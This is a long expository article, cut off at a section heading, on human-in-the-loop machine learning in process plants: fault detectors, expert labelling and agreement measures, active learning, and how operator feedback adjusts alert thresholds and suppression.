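# Human-in-the-loop machine learning in process plants: expert labelling, retraining, alert review and operator trust

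## What these tools do and who uses them

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people label a model's training data, check and correct its output, and decide when it needs retraining. Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, power stations and water works, handle material in continuous flows or batches. In these plants, those people are the operators, engineers and maintenance staff who already know the equipment. Most of the models detect faults. Others estimate quantities that cannot be measured quickly, or recommend actions.

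*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 900-megawatt coal unit at the Boxberg power station in Germany. Four or five operators run the unit around the clock in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. Almost nothing happens on a good shift, but when something goes wrong, an operator may have to search dozens or even hundreds of signals across many screens. Success depends heavily on the operator's experience and alertness at the time. The machine-learning tool is meant to shorten that search.

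### From sensor to shutdown

Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and the control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters in response. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller compares, say, the level in a tank with the level the operator has asked for (the set point) and opens or closes a valve until the two match. Operators watch the loops on screens, change set points and sometimes switch a valve to manual control.

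A data archive, which engineers call the historian, stores the readings with their timestamps, and models train on it. The Boxberg export contains more than three terabytes of data from ten years, including sensor signals and past alarms.

An alarm alerts the operator when a reading leaves its permitted range. IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, defines it as a signal, typically a sound with a flashing message, of a problem that requires the operator to act. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that a widely used industry guide sets a maximum average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator in steady running, or 144 a day. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and they routinely ignored them.

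A separate safety system backs up the operator. If a pressure keeps rising and neither the control system nor the operator lowers it, the safety system shuts the equipment down automatically. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes it as being there "just in case". The separation matters because operators respond to alarms manually, and people make mistakes, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out.

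### Where the machine-learning tool sits

The tool usually sits beside this chain and reads from it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies issued joint guidance in December 2025, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts the uses by plant layer:

| Plant layer | What it does | Typical use of machine learning |
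|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Measure the process and act on it | Source of training data |
| Local controllers | Run the control loops | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies |
| Control-room systems | Show the process and its alarms | Early warning of equipment faults |
| Site-wide systems, including the historian | Store and combine data | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
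| Business networks | Plan and report | Language models working on exported data |

The table has no row for the safety system. CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For other uses, they recommend that plants send data out to the model without giving it a standing connection back in, keep a human in the loop wherever a model could influence control, and decide in advance how poor performance must be before the plant returns to its non-AI systems. This is only advice, and there are exceptions in practice. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, mentions a learned controller for the level of a chemical tank that a conventional controller could not handle. Bye accepts such uses if the component is confined, because engineers can test a component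 with few inputs and outputs, and back-up systems can catch its failures. A system that answers correctly 94% of the time may be good enough for many purposes, but nuclear process control works with failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁶.

In most plants the model only advises. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) expect machine learning to highlight information or recommend a decision while responsibility stays with the human. The five Boxberg operators whom Dix and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI could alert them but should never intervene by itself.

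### Three kinds of model

An unsupervised detector needs no examples of faults. Its developers train it on data from normal operation, and it then scores how far current data depart from them. Boxberg uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings of many sensors into a few numbers and rebuilds the readings from those. The network rebuilds normal data accurately but makes large errors on unfamiliar data. If *xᵢ* is the reading of sensor *i* and *x̂ᵢ* the rebuilt value, a common score is the sum of the squared errors, Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)², and the detector raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Because the score is a sum over sensors, it also shows which ones contributed most. An older method, principal component analysis, does the same with linear combinations of sensors and yields two statistics, one for broken relationships among readings (*Q*) and one for unusually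 large movements within the normal pattern (*T*²). In *OperAItor* (2026), the experimenters added a false offset to a reactor's pressure sensor. The monitor confirmed a fault within a minute, mainly through *Q*, because the pressure reading was no longer consistent with the others. The larger *T*² response came about half an hour later, after the controller had acted on the false pressure and disturbed the process.

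Such a detector finds unusual behaviour, which may not be a fault. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a new load, a different control strategy or a change in the weather can produce errors that look exactly like those caused by a fault.

A supervised classifier is trained on stretches of data labelled with names such as "normal", "pump trip" or "blocked vent", and it assigns one of those names to new data. Where labels exist, supervised methods usually do better than unsupervised ones, according to *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory. But an ordinary classifier cannot name a fault that was missing from its training data, and different faults can start with the same symptoms. In *OperAItor*, a diagnoser that used rules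 of thumb rather than a trained classifier ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios and in the top three in all 20. Most of its wrong first choices were faults with similar early signs. Semi-supervised methods need labels for only part of the data. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found no general guidelines for choosing among these strategies by the amount of data available.

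A soft sensor estimates a physical or chemical property that instruments cannot measure directly or continuously. One would be useful in the laboratory distillation plant that Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues built in Kaiserslautern and describe in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025). The plant's control system stores every sensor reading each second, but staff draw a liquid sample by syringe only about every 20 minutes to analyse its composition by gas chromatography. A model trained on pairs of sensor readings and laboratory results could estimate the composition during the roughly 1,200 seconds between samples. The laboratory results serve as the labels, so experts judge which samples to trust and when the estimates differ too much from them.

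### One turn of the cycle

For example, a heat exchanger may use water to cool a hot product. Over months, deposits build up on the tubes (fouling), so less heat passes through them. At first, the controller compensates by opening the cooling-water valve further when the product leaves slightly too warm, which returns the temperature to its set point. The temperature stays within its limits, so no alarm sounds, but the valve is now 55% open at a load that used to need 40%.

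A detector trained on months of fault-free operation still reconstructs the valve position as roughly 40%. The difference between this value and the measured position raises the score gradually over the weeks until it crosses the threshold. The operator on shift then sees an alert that lists the valve as the largest contributor to the score.

*Review.* The operator has only minutes to review the alert and has other work to do. Warmer cooling water or a higher load would also open the valve, so the operator checks those trends first. The operator may also send a colleague to look, because some problems can be noticed only on site. A Boxberg field operator gave the example of an engine that sounds wrong. The Boxberg dashboard has one control for confirming or rejecting an alert and another for adding a note.

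Days later, a process engineer labels the event in the archive, where the whole trend is visible. The engineer names the event and marks when the fouling began to matter and when the crew cleaned the tubes. The maintenance record may show whether it was fouling at all, but the starting date is harder to determine, and two engineers may well choose different ones.

*Retrain.* A data scientist now removes the fouled weeks from the detector's training data. If they stayed in, the next version would treat a half-blocked exchanger as normal and raise no alert. The data scientist can also use those weeks as an example of fouling when training a classifier. Retraining a complex model takes hours or days, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a 2025 guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, a European research consortium.

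To test the new version, the data scientist runs it on periods it was not trained on, which the process engineer helps choose. These periods should include an earlier case of fouling, which should raise an alert, and a hot spell with a clean exchanger, which should not. CISA and its partners recommend testing it outside the production system first.

*Release.* The engineer responsible for the unit approves the new version, which then replaces the old one. The data scientist keeps the old version in case the plant has to go back to it, and logs the inputs and outputs of both. The cycle then starts again with new data from the plant.

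The process engineer and the data scientist can spend days on their work, and a maintenance engineer planning the next cleaning looks even further ahead. Only the operator has to keep up with the process as it runs. Kotriwala and colleagues add that process engineers bring strong theoretical training to a diagnosis, while an operator's skill often rests on experience with one plant.

### Review during a shift and review at a desk

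Reviewing an alert during a shift is a different job from reviewing the same alert later at a desk. During a shift, the reviewer has to decide whether to act before anyone knows how the event will end, and wrongly rejecting the alert lets a fault continue. At a desk, the outcome is often known, but it is too late to go and listen to the pump, and a mistake enters the labels used to train the next model. Bye expects human oversight to be easier away from the control loop because engineers have time to think through the implications, though maintenance mistakes can also go unnoticed in a plant until they affect safety.

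According to the Idaho report, many anomalies flagged at nuclear plants wait days or weeks for someone to examine them, and a main cause is the number of false alerts.

Two measures describe that burden. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real events, and *recall* is the share of real events that raise an alert. Suppose a detector scores each of the 8,760 hours in a year, twelve of those hours contain a real event, and it catches ten. Its recall is 83%. If it also sends an alert in 1% of the ordinary hours, it produces about 87 false alerts, and its precision is about 10%. Precision falls further as faults become rarer, which is why CISA and its partners ask plants to compare false alerts with the base rate of true ones. Both measures vary with *drift*, which is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. A replaced valve or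 a new feedstock can cause it.

*Trust* is what an operator believes about an aid, and *reliance* is whether the operator acts on its advice. Bye notes that a user may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of fully checking the available information. An operator who acts on wrong advice makes a *commission error*. *Situation awareness* means knowing what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found in a simulated control room that situation awareness may decline as operators come to depend on advice.

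### Why real faults are rare and labels scarce

*TARD* (2025) observes that failures in hydropower stations and chemical works are rare by design and wear develops slowly, so most datasets contain very few faults or none. Ten years of readings may show mostly normal operation and only a few cases of any one fault, which may have occurred under operating conditions that no longer apply.

Researchers often use simulation instead. The standard benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant with 20 simulated faults (*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, 2026). Nobody has to label its data by hand, because the experimenter switches each fault on. It is doubtful how far success on the benchmark carries over to real equipment. Arweiler and colleagues had excellent results on it but very poor ones in preliminary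 tests of the same methods on their own distillation plant. They then ran 119 experiments there, many with faults they caused on purpose, which an operating company can hardly do, and published the data with expert annotations.

Control systems record emergency trips and valve interlocks with exact times, and *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that plants can use these logs and maintenance archives to label fault periods at almost no extra cost. Idaho National Laboratory tried a similar approach with the condition reports that nuclear plants must file for every issue, and found on simulated data that partial labels helped separate true anomalies from false ones. However, trip logs favour sudden and severe faults. An exchanger that fouls for four months without causing a trip leaves at most a dated cleaning order, so someone who knows the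 unit still has to review the trend and decide when the fouling began.

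## How experts label events, and how far they agree

Two engineers may disagree about when a heat exchanger began to foul. One then labels the readings between their two dates as fouling and the other labels them as normal operation, so a model will learn something different from each engineer. A label therefore needs dates as well as a name, and a plant needs to know how closely its experts agree before it trains a model on their judgement.

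### What a label records

For the fouled heat exchanger, a complete label might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 3 March (give or take two weeks) to 28 June | Decides which readings count as fouling |
| Signals | Cooling-water valve position, water flow | Shows where in the data the event is visible |
| Type | Fouling | Gives a classifier the name to learn |
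| Operating condition | Steady load, warm cooling water | Separates a fault from an ordinary change |
| Confidence | High for the type, low for the start | Lets the data scientist leave out doubtful stretches |
| Author and date | Process engineer 2, on 9 July, from the archive | Lets others ask questions and compare experts |
| Evidence | Cleaning order, photograph of the tubes | Lets a later reviewer check the label |

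Published schemes include some of these fields. In *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field*, Bassey, Bassey and Fakiyesi (2026) labelled 236 events at a former offshore oil field. They recorded the well, dates, signals, type and documented reason for each label, and published these records so that others can contest them. In *TimeSeries2Report prompting enables adaptive large language model management of lithium-ion batteries* (2025), five battery experts marked each stretch of data as normal or abnormal. For abnormal stretches, they also named the affected variables and cells and briefly described the symptom.

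The Brazilian oil company Petrobras uses a more detailed scheme for its wells. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset in which each one-second observation has two labels. The class label records normal operation or names a fault, such as ice-like crystals (hydrates) forming in the production line. The state label records the well's operating status, such as producing, shut in or restarting. With both labels, a model can learn that the same pressure is normal in a closed well but a warning sign in an open one. For seven of the nine fault types, a separate code marks the transition from normal operation to the fully developed fault.

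That code helps because experts often find it hard to tell when a fault started. *Real-Time Event Detection with Random Forests and Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2023) gives a safety-valve example from the Petrobras data, in which the expert labelled the faulty stage as starting about 15,000 seconds into the record, although the fault had probably begun earlier. If a data scientist tests a detector against such a label, a correct early alert counts as a false one.

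### Why "don't know" must be an allowed answer

An expert who has to choose between "normal" and "fault" will sometimes guess, and the guess looks the same in the training data as a confident judgement. Vargas and colleagues' scheme avoids this by letting experts mark either the fault or the state of the well as "Unknown". The data scientist can then leave those periods out of training and testing, or ask a second expert to label them.

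Labellers can often be unsure whether a change is real. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), a study of software rather than plants, 11 people marked changes in performance measurements. In 30.3% of cases, they were unsure or could not tell a change from noise.

A labelling tool should also store "don't know" separately from a missing answer. An operator who studied a trend and could not decide has told the data scientist something about the trend, but a missing answer may only mean that the operator was busy.

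### Live labels and later labels on a grinding machine

Labelling, like reviewing alerts, involves a trade-off between an operator on shift, who can inspect the equipment, and an engineer at a desk, who has more time.

*Collecting Labels for Rare Anomalies via Direct Human Feedback* (Reich, Mansour and Van Laerhoven, 2019) compared labels given live with labels given later for a grinding machine. The machine was in a factory, not a process plant, and its operators worked in shifts, one at a time. Vibration sensors recorded 123,942 signals over several weeks. When a detector flagged a signal as suspicious, a flashing light and a sound called the operator to a screen beside the machine. The operator could mark the signal as normal, name the type of anomaly, report a deliberate change to the process, or press "Don't know/skip".

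Two detectors flagged signals. The first flagged a signal when the vibration passed a fixed amplitude, to catch "whirr", a fault in which a workpiece picks up the speed of the grinding wheel and flies out of its support. The second compared the whole signal with an average normal signal, so it could also find subtler deviations.

Operators responded to 73.0% of the amplitude detector's proposals, counting "don't know" as a response. The rate for the other detector was 12.7%, or 50.8% excluding one burst of 177 consecutive proposals on 23 and 24 April. Reich and colleagues assume that the operators reviewed the burst carefully and that one review covered several proposals. But the signals in the burst deviated only slightly from normal, and the operators may have stopped answering. A plant that relies on live labels should probably plan for the 12.7% rate, because any outdated detector can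 produce such a burst.

On the first day, operators rejected unusually many proposals and never answered "don't know". After that, they rejected proposals less often and gave uncertain answers more often. Reich and colleagues interpret this as a settling-in period in which operators came to trust the detectors more and to take small deviations seriously. If they are right, the first day's labels contain too many "normal" entries, and a plant should treat the first days as practice. However, they had no independent record of the machine's condition on most days, so they could not check whether the later answers were more accurate.

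Three experts later reviewed the proposals from 12 to 24 April using only the stored signals. Live and later labels can be compared for 37 signals, taking the majority answer of the three reviewers:

| Live label | Signals | Same label later | Other later labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know | 16 | 3 | Whirr 6, normal 5, other anomaly 1, misplaced workpiece 1 |
| Normal | 10 | 4 | Whirr 5, don't know 1 |
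| Whirr | 5 | 1 | Don't know 4 |
| Other anomaly | 3 | 2 | Normal 1 |
| Grinding-wheel fault | 3 | 0 | Whirr 3 |

Only 10 of the 37 live labels match the later ones. Much of the mismatch comes from "don't know" answers in one set or the other. Excluding these leaves 16 signals. For 10 of them, the live and later labels agree on whether the signal was normal or abnormal.

The live operators had a large advantage over the later reviewers because they could see the machine. Around 16 April, several whirring workpieces in a row damaged the grinding wheel. The operators inspected the wheel, confirmed the damage and labelled three signals as a grinding-wheel fault. All three reviewers labelled the same signals as whirr, because damage caused by whirring produces a similar pattern and they could not inspect the wheel.

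Unlike the operators, the reviewers had time. They identified whirr in half of the signals that operators had called normal, and some kind of anomaly in half of those marked "don't know". If "don't know" had not been an option and the operators had chosen "normal" instead, eight more probable anomalies would have entered the training data as normal operation. One reviewer recognised from a slightly short signal that the machine had been processing the wrong type of workpiece.

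Reich and colleagues conclude that live labelling works for clear, familiar faults, while subtle ones need longer examination. They treat the later labels as the truth because the three reviewers mostly agreed. The damaged wheel is a reason for caution, because people looking at the same incomplete evidence can all agree and still miss something.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to a process plant. The grinding machine repeats a cycle that lasts seconds, whereas a heat exchanger fouls over months, so an operator sees only a small part of the event during a shift. The equipment may also be far from the control room. Both differences probably make live labelling harder, although an operator's note about an odd noise or smell would still help the engineer who labels the event later.

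### What counts as an event

The experts at the grinding machine had a list of known faults, but in many plants people do not agree on what deserves a label. Gleeson, Husband and colleagues (2023) studied this question with 48 drinking water specialists in *Algorithms to mimic human interpretation of turbidity events*. Their data were measurements of turbidity, or cloudiness, from the pipe networks that carry water to customers, not from treatment works. Turbidity is measured in NTU, and UK rules allow at most 1 NTU in water leaving the works and 4 NTU at the tap.

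The specialists marked events in six turbidity records, each 16 to 75 days long. One record was artificial, spliced together to contain several theoretical types of event. The task took about ten minutes. They saw no flow data, sensor locations or customer complaints. Most worked from a broad definition of an event as "a noteworthy period of data to be flagged for further consideration".

The four sessions had 8, 9, 12 and 19 participants. A water company's modelling team ran the third session without the researchers and counted only events that required immediate action, meaning turbidity above 4 NTU or at least two customer contacts. This group marked the least data of the four, which Gleeson and colleagues attribute to the stricter definition.

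Large events also made participants less likely to label smaller ones. In the two records with peaks above 4 NTU, participants mostly ignored smaller rises, but they marked rises of similar size as events in the other records, where nothing larger was present. This is partly because a tall peak stretches the plot's vertical axis and flattens everything else. In one of the two records, no more than a fifth of participants marked any point outside the large event. An algorithm tuned on the quieter records gave a score of 0.7 about half a day before that event began. A labelling tool could reduce the effect by letting the expert rescale the plot, or by showing quiet and dramatic periods separately.

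Gleeson and colleagues did not force the 48 answers into a single verdict. They coded each person's answer at each 15-minute reading as 1 (event) or 0 (no event) and took the average:

*s*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ*(*t*)

Here *yᵢ*(*t*) is the answer of participant *i* at time *t*, and *n* is the number of participants. The score runs from 0, if nobody marked the reading, to 1, if everybody did. In the artificial record, a burst of loosened pipe deposits reached a score of 0.68. A single high reading, a shift in the baseline and a stronger daily cycle never scored above 0.3.

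The score shows how many people disagreed but not why. For example, the third session supplied 12 of the 48 participants. If the other 36 all marked a small rise and these 12 left it out because their definition was stricter, the score would be 0.75, the same as if a quarter of the specialists had doubted the event. A plant that averages labels should therefore keep the individual answers and the instructions that each group received.

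### Labels from trip logs and maintenance records

Trip logs and maintenance records are incomplete, but even a few recorded events can be valuable. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* compared supervised and unsupervised detectors on data from computer servers and a water-treatment test plant. The supervised detectors did badly with one to three labelled events, but the study's own simple supervised model outperformed the unsupervised detectors once it had five to seven.

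Those labels were clean, while real records contain late entries, misdated jobs and maintenance periods that look like faults. The same study deliberately added errors to the server data. When it flipped the labels on up to 10% of individual time points, its supervised model still scored between 19.0 and 23.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 15.3 for an unsupervised model that used no labels. Errors in whole blocks did more harm. When 3 to 5% of the data consisted of normal stretches wrongly labelled as faults, the supervised models located events less precisely than the unsupervised one on one of the measures. A wrong date in a maintenance record produces this kind of block error, so the exact start and end of each labelled event are worth an expert's check.

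Missing entries are harder to find. Gleeson and colleagues cite earlier work on UK water networks in which researchers could link only 28% of detected events to a customer contact or a hydraulic disturbance. The other 72% may have been false detections or real events that nobody recorded, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone.

The Volve oil field had no fault log, so Bassey and colleagues wrote rules to find candidate events in nine years of daily readings. One rule flags a loss of productivity when a well's smoothed oil rate falls by more than 30% in 30 days while its valve stays open. They accepted a candidate only if the field's development plan described a physical mechanism for that kind of event. This gave 88 shut-ins, 79 restarts and 59 cases of unstable gas injection, but only five cases each of the two gradual problems, water breakthrough and lost productivity.

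The plan confirms that such events can happen at Volve, but not that any particular one did. As a check, Bassey and colleagues ran an unsupervised detector, which did not use the labels. It scored a labelled day higher than a normal day about 82% of the time, so the labels are not arbitrary. But the detector and the labelling rules use the same sensor data. Bassey and colleagues also point out that a model trained on these labels partly learns to reproduce the rules, and they warn against presenting such a model as a detector of confirmed faults.

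### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement says little when events are rare. Suppose that experts A and B each label 1,000 one-hour windows of plant data:

| | B marks an event | B marks no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks an event | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A marks no event | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The two experts agree on 975 of the 1,000 windows (97.5%), but both marked only 15 of the 40 windows that at least one of them marked. Most of their agreement is on windows that neither marked, so an expert who marked nothing would still agree with A 97% of the time.

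*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement. The other term, *pₑ*, is the share to expect if both experts had marked the same number of windows as before but at random. In the example, A marks 3% of windows and B marks 2.5%, so:

*pₑ* = 0.03 × 0.025 + 0.97 × 0.975 = 0.9465

κ = (0.975 − 0.9465) / (1 − 0.9465) ≈ 0.53

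A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The expert who never marks anything scores exactly 0. Kappa between live and later labels is about 0.05 for the 37 signals from the grinding machine, and about 0.28 for the 16 signals judged normal or abnormal in both sets of labels.

Kappa does not distinguish disagreement about when an event starts and ends from disagreement about whether it happened. The table above could describe a single event that A places in hours 1 to 30 and B in hours 16 to 40, or several short events, some of which one expert missed. The first case calls for a better rule about boundaries, and the second for a discussion of what counts as an event. Counting matching events as well as matching windows, with some tolerance for the exact time, helps tell these cases apart. The Mozilla study did this for 5,781 marked changes and allowed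 a difference of five data points. All annotators of a series agreed on 24% of the changes, while only one person marked 22% of them.

Expert agreement varied between two other studies from outside process plants. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two safety experts assigned roles to statements from accident reports and reached kappas of 0.83 to 0.91. In *ARFBench* (2026), two domain experts answered questions about measurements from software incidents and reached 0.67. The non-specialists agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.67 to 0.71).

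The accident study had advantages that a plant can partly copy. Its definitions and decision rules were final before the labelling began. The experts also received text already divided into units, so they never had to decide where each one started and ended. An engineer who labels a trend usually has to find where each event starts and ends as well as label it, so agreement will probably be lower.

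### Settling disagreement

The experts should label events independently before discussing them. In the accident study, neither expert could see the other's labels, and the researchers measured agreement before settling the differences. If the experts discuss each case first, they may agree more, but plant staff can no longer tell how uncertain the label was.

If the experts disagree about the cause, physical evidence should come first. A photograph of fouled tubes is better evidence than opinions about the trend. Where no physical evidence exists, a majority vote is a simple option. The five battery experts settled each label this way and combined the symptom descriptions of those in the majority. But few plants have five people who know the same unit well, and a vote can overrule the one person who inspected the equipment. At the grinding machine, for example, a vote among the later reviewers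 would have removed the wheel damage label.

If the experts agree on the event but not on its start, the data scientist can leave the disputed days out of training or give them a transition code, as Petrobras does. If they disagree about whether something is worth labelling, the definition needs revising. Gleeson and colleagues proposed three levels for turbidity, with boundaries at 2 and 4 NTU. Staff who respond to emergencies can use the top level, while those who plan pipe cleaning can also study the small rises. If the disagreement can't be resolved, the label should stay "unknown".

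### Separating the analyst's work from the expert's

All this takes up the time of people who are usually busy running the plant. *EVENT* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this. A data analyst normally consults the expert at every step, from checking the data to setting thresholds. Under EVENT, the analyst does most of this alone by following written rules and templates, and the expert comes in mainly at the end to interpret a report of finished events.

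The analyst's software validates the data, cleans them, runs several detectors, groups the suspicious points into events and produces the report. Each event has a time interval, a list of affected signals, a description of how each signal deviated and a priority score. The score depends on the size of the deviation, its duration and the number of signals involved, and it only sets the order of review. The expert still has to decide what caused the event and how serious it was. Between steps, automatic checks look for problems such as wrong units, duplicate timestamps and frozen sensors. They caught all 70 data errors that the developers had planted, but this test did not cover plant faults.

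The developers also ran the method on a year of data from 40 signals at a thermal power plant. In the test period of 11,692 samples, it produced 23 events, while a simpler approach that used one detector and merged neighbouring points produced 120 segments. An expert can review 23 events much more quickly than 120 segments, but the events lasted 4.6 days on average and covered about 88% of the test period. The developers think this happened because the plant was running differently from the period on which they had calibrated the detectors. The number of events ranged from 15 to 40 as the detection threshold changed.

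No expert had labelled this dataset, so the developers could not check whether the 23 events were real. They also have not tested whether an analyst without plant knowledge can use the method, or how much of the expert's time it saves. An expert who sees only finished events cannot easily notice an event that the detectors missed or a boundary that the software misplaced. A plant using the method could let experts redraw the boundaries and could add a few unflagged periods to each report, but it would then face the wider problem of choosing which data to show them.

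## How labels are chosen and used to correct a model

An engineer who can label ten stretches of data in an afternoon may face an archive of thousands. In *active learning*, software uses the model's own output to pick the stretches whose labels should improve the model most. It sends each request for a label to an "oracle", such as a human expert, until a fixed budget runs out. The aim is to reach a given performance with as few requests as possible, according to the review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025).

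### Asking about the uncertain cases

The simplest rule is to ask where the model is least sure. A two-class model gives each stretch of data *x* a probability *p*(*x*) that it shows a fault, and the rule picks the stretch whose probability is nearest to 0.5:

*x*\* = argmin |*p*(*x*) − 0.5|

Suppose a model that recognises fouling gives these probabilities for five days:

| Day | Probability of fouling | Distance from 0.5 |
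|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The engineer labels day C first. The data scientist then retrains the model, recalculates the probabilities and asks the engineer to label the day whose probability is now nearest to 0.5. Labels for days A and E would probably only confirm the model's answer. If the detector produces a score instead of a probability, the data scientist picks the day whose score is nearest to the alert threshold.

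Most active learning methods choose which readings to label from a fixed archive. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (Capezza, Lepore and Paynabar, 2024) addresses the harder case of live data, where the software must decide immediately whether to request a label for each new reading. It can't compare that reading with later ones that might be more useful, but its request can reach the operator while there is still time to inspect the equipment.

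### The cold start

The uncertainty rule needs a model trained on examples of both classes. If the first 200 labels are all "normal", a classifier trained on them gives every stretch a fault probability near zero. The highest may be 0.04, and that stretch may well be noisy rather than faulty. The problem returns with each new type of fault. After an engineer has labelled several pump trips, the model may still give a blocked vent a probability of 0.02 because it looks nothing like a pump trip, and the rule will then never select it for labelling.

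Random selection alone is not enough because faults are so rare. If 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year contain a fault, a random sample of 100 hours has only about a 13% chance of including any of them.

It works better to begin with unsupervised detectors, which need no labels, and to ask about unusual data as well as uncertain data. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Efficient Interactive Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, start from five such detectors and rank each point by a sum:

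*Q*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) + α*H*(*x*) + β*U*(*x*) + γ*D*(*x*) + δ*P*(*x*)

*A* is high where the detectors disagree, and *H* is high where many of them return no result. *U* is high where the output of the classifier trained on the labels so far is close to 0.5. *D* is high for points unlike those already labelled, so that the expert isn't asked about the same event repeatedly. *P* is the average anomaly score. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms.

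Guo and colleagues tested this on data from web services, not plants, and used known answers in place of a person. Each round covered one segment of 100 to 800 readings. The table shows average precision, which averages precision over the whole range of recall (1 is perfect), after 5 and 100 rounds:

| How the segments were chosen | Yahoo | KPI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 → 0.27 | 0.06 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.40 |
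| Uncertain only | 0.16 → 0.53 | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.38 |
| Mixed | 0.33 → 0.59 | 0.09 → 0.40 | 0.21 → 0.44 |
| Mixed, with each label spread to similar points | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.43 |
| Best unsupervised detector, no labels | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The mixed rule had the clearest advantage over uncertainty alone on the Yahoo data, where it did as well after 50 rounds as the uncertainty rule did after 100. On the KPI data, after 20 rounds, every method that used labels was still worse than the best unsupervised detector. A plant should therefore keep its unsupervised detector running until the new model outperforms it on test data.

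Random samples are useful in later rounds of labelling. On the Microsoft data, the uncertainty rule scored higher than random selection after 20 rounds (0.31 against 0.25) but slightly lower after 100. Guo and colleagues suspect that labelling only uncertain cases leaves the training data unrepresentative. Including a few random stretches of data in each batch would counter this. It would also help an engineer estimate how many events the detector misses, because these stretches are chosen independently of the detector.

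### Tests on industrial processes

Capezza and colleagues developed their method for spot welding in car factories. Sensors record the electrical resistance of every weld at almost no cost, but labelling a weld requires a slow and expensive ultrasonic test. The method models the process as moving between a few hidden states, one normal and the others faulty, and each label reveals the state at one moment. To avoid the cold start, it begins with a short period that the engineers assume to be normal. It then splits a fixed labelling budget between welds that are hard for the model to classify and welds that may come from a state nobody has labelled yet. Capezza and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing ones on data where faults are rare and the process drifts.

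On the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, *SensorSCAN* (2022) tested how few labels a model needs, but not how to choose them. The model first learned patterns from unlabelled simulation runs. Training it further on one labelled run of each fault then gave results almost comparable to training with all the labels. This is encouraging for plants with few labels, but a real plant may have no complete record of some faults.

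*Online Active Learning for Soft Sensor Development using Semi-Supervised Autoencoders* (2022) applies active learning to soft sensors to decide which samples are worth analysing in the laboratory.

### Moving a threshold or suppressing an alert

The quickest way to use labels is to adjust the alert threshold. Suppose a detector raises an alert when its score passes 0.60. Engineers reject alerts that scored 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70, and confirm alerts that scored 0.75, 0.82 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.72 would have removed the three false alerts and kept the three real ones. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes earlier work that adjusts the threshold this way and guarantees a limit on the false-positive rate.

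The harm from one wrong label depends on how the software sets the threshold. If the software sets it just above the highest rejected score, an engineer who wrongly rejects the 0.82 alert raises the threshold past 0.82, and the plant also stops getting an alert for the fault that scored 0.75. A threshold at the 95th percentile of several hundred normal scores would hardly move. Under either rule, the threshold applies to every kind of fault, so rejecting false alerts from one noisy sensor can cause the model to miss a faint fault somewhere else.

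Suppression is more selective, because it removes only alerts that resemble a rejected one. In *MTV*, Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2021) built this into an annotation tool for satellite data. The software slides the shape of the rejected segment along the same signal to find close matches. It can compare the shapes point by point or allow one to be stretched in time. It then removes any alerts that overlap the matches.

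If the rejected alert was about a real fault, alerts about similar faults also disappear from the list, including those that might have revealed the mistake. Matching alerts on one signal at a time adds to the risk. Hot weather and fouling both open the cooling-water valve, so rejecting a hot-weather alert could suppress a later alert about fouling. A plant could limit the damage by giving each suppression an expiry date and keeping a list of suppressed alerts.

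### Training on a few labels with Deep SAD

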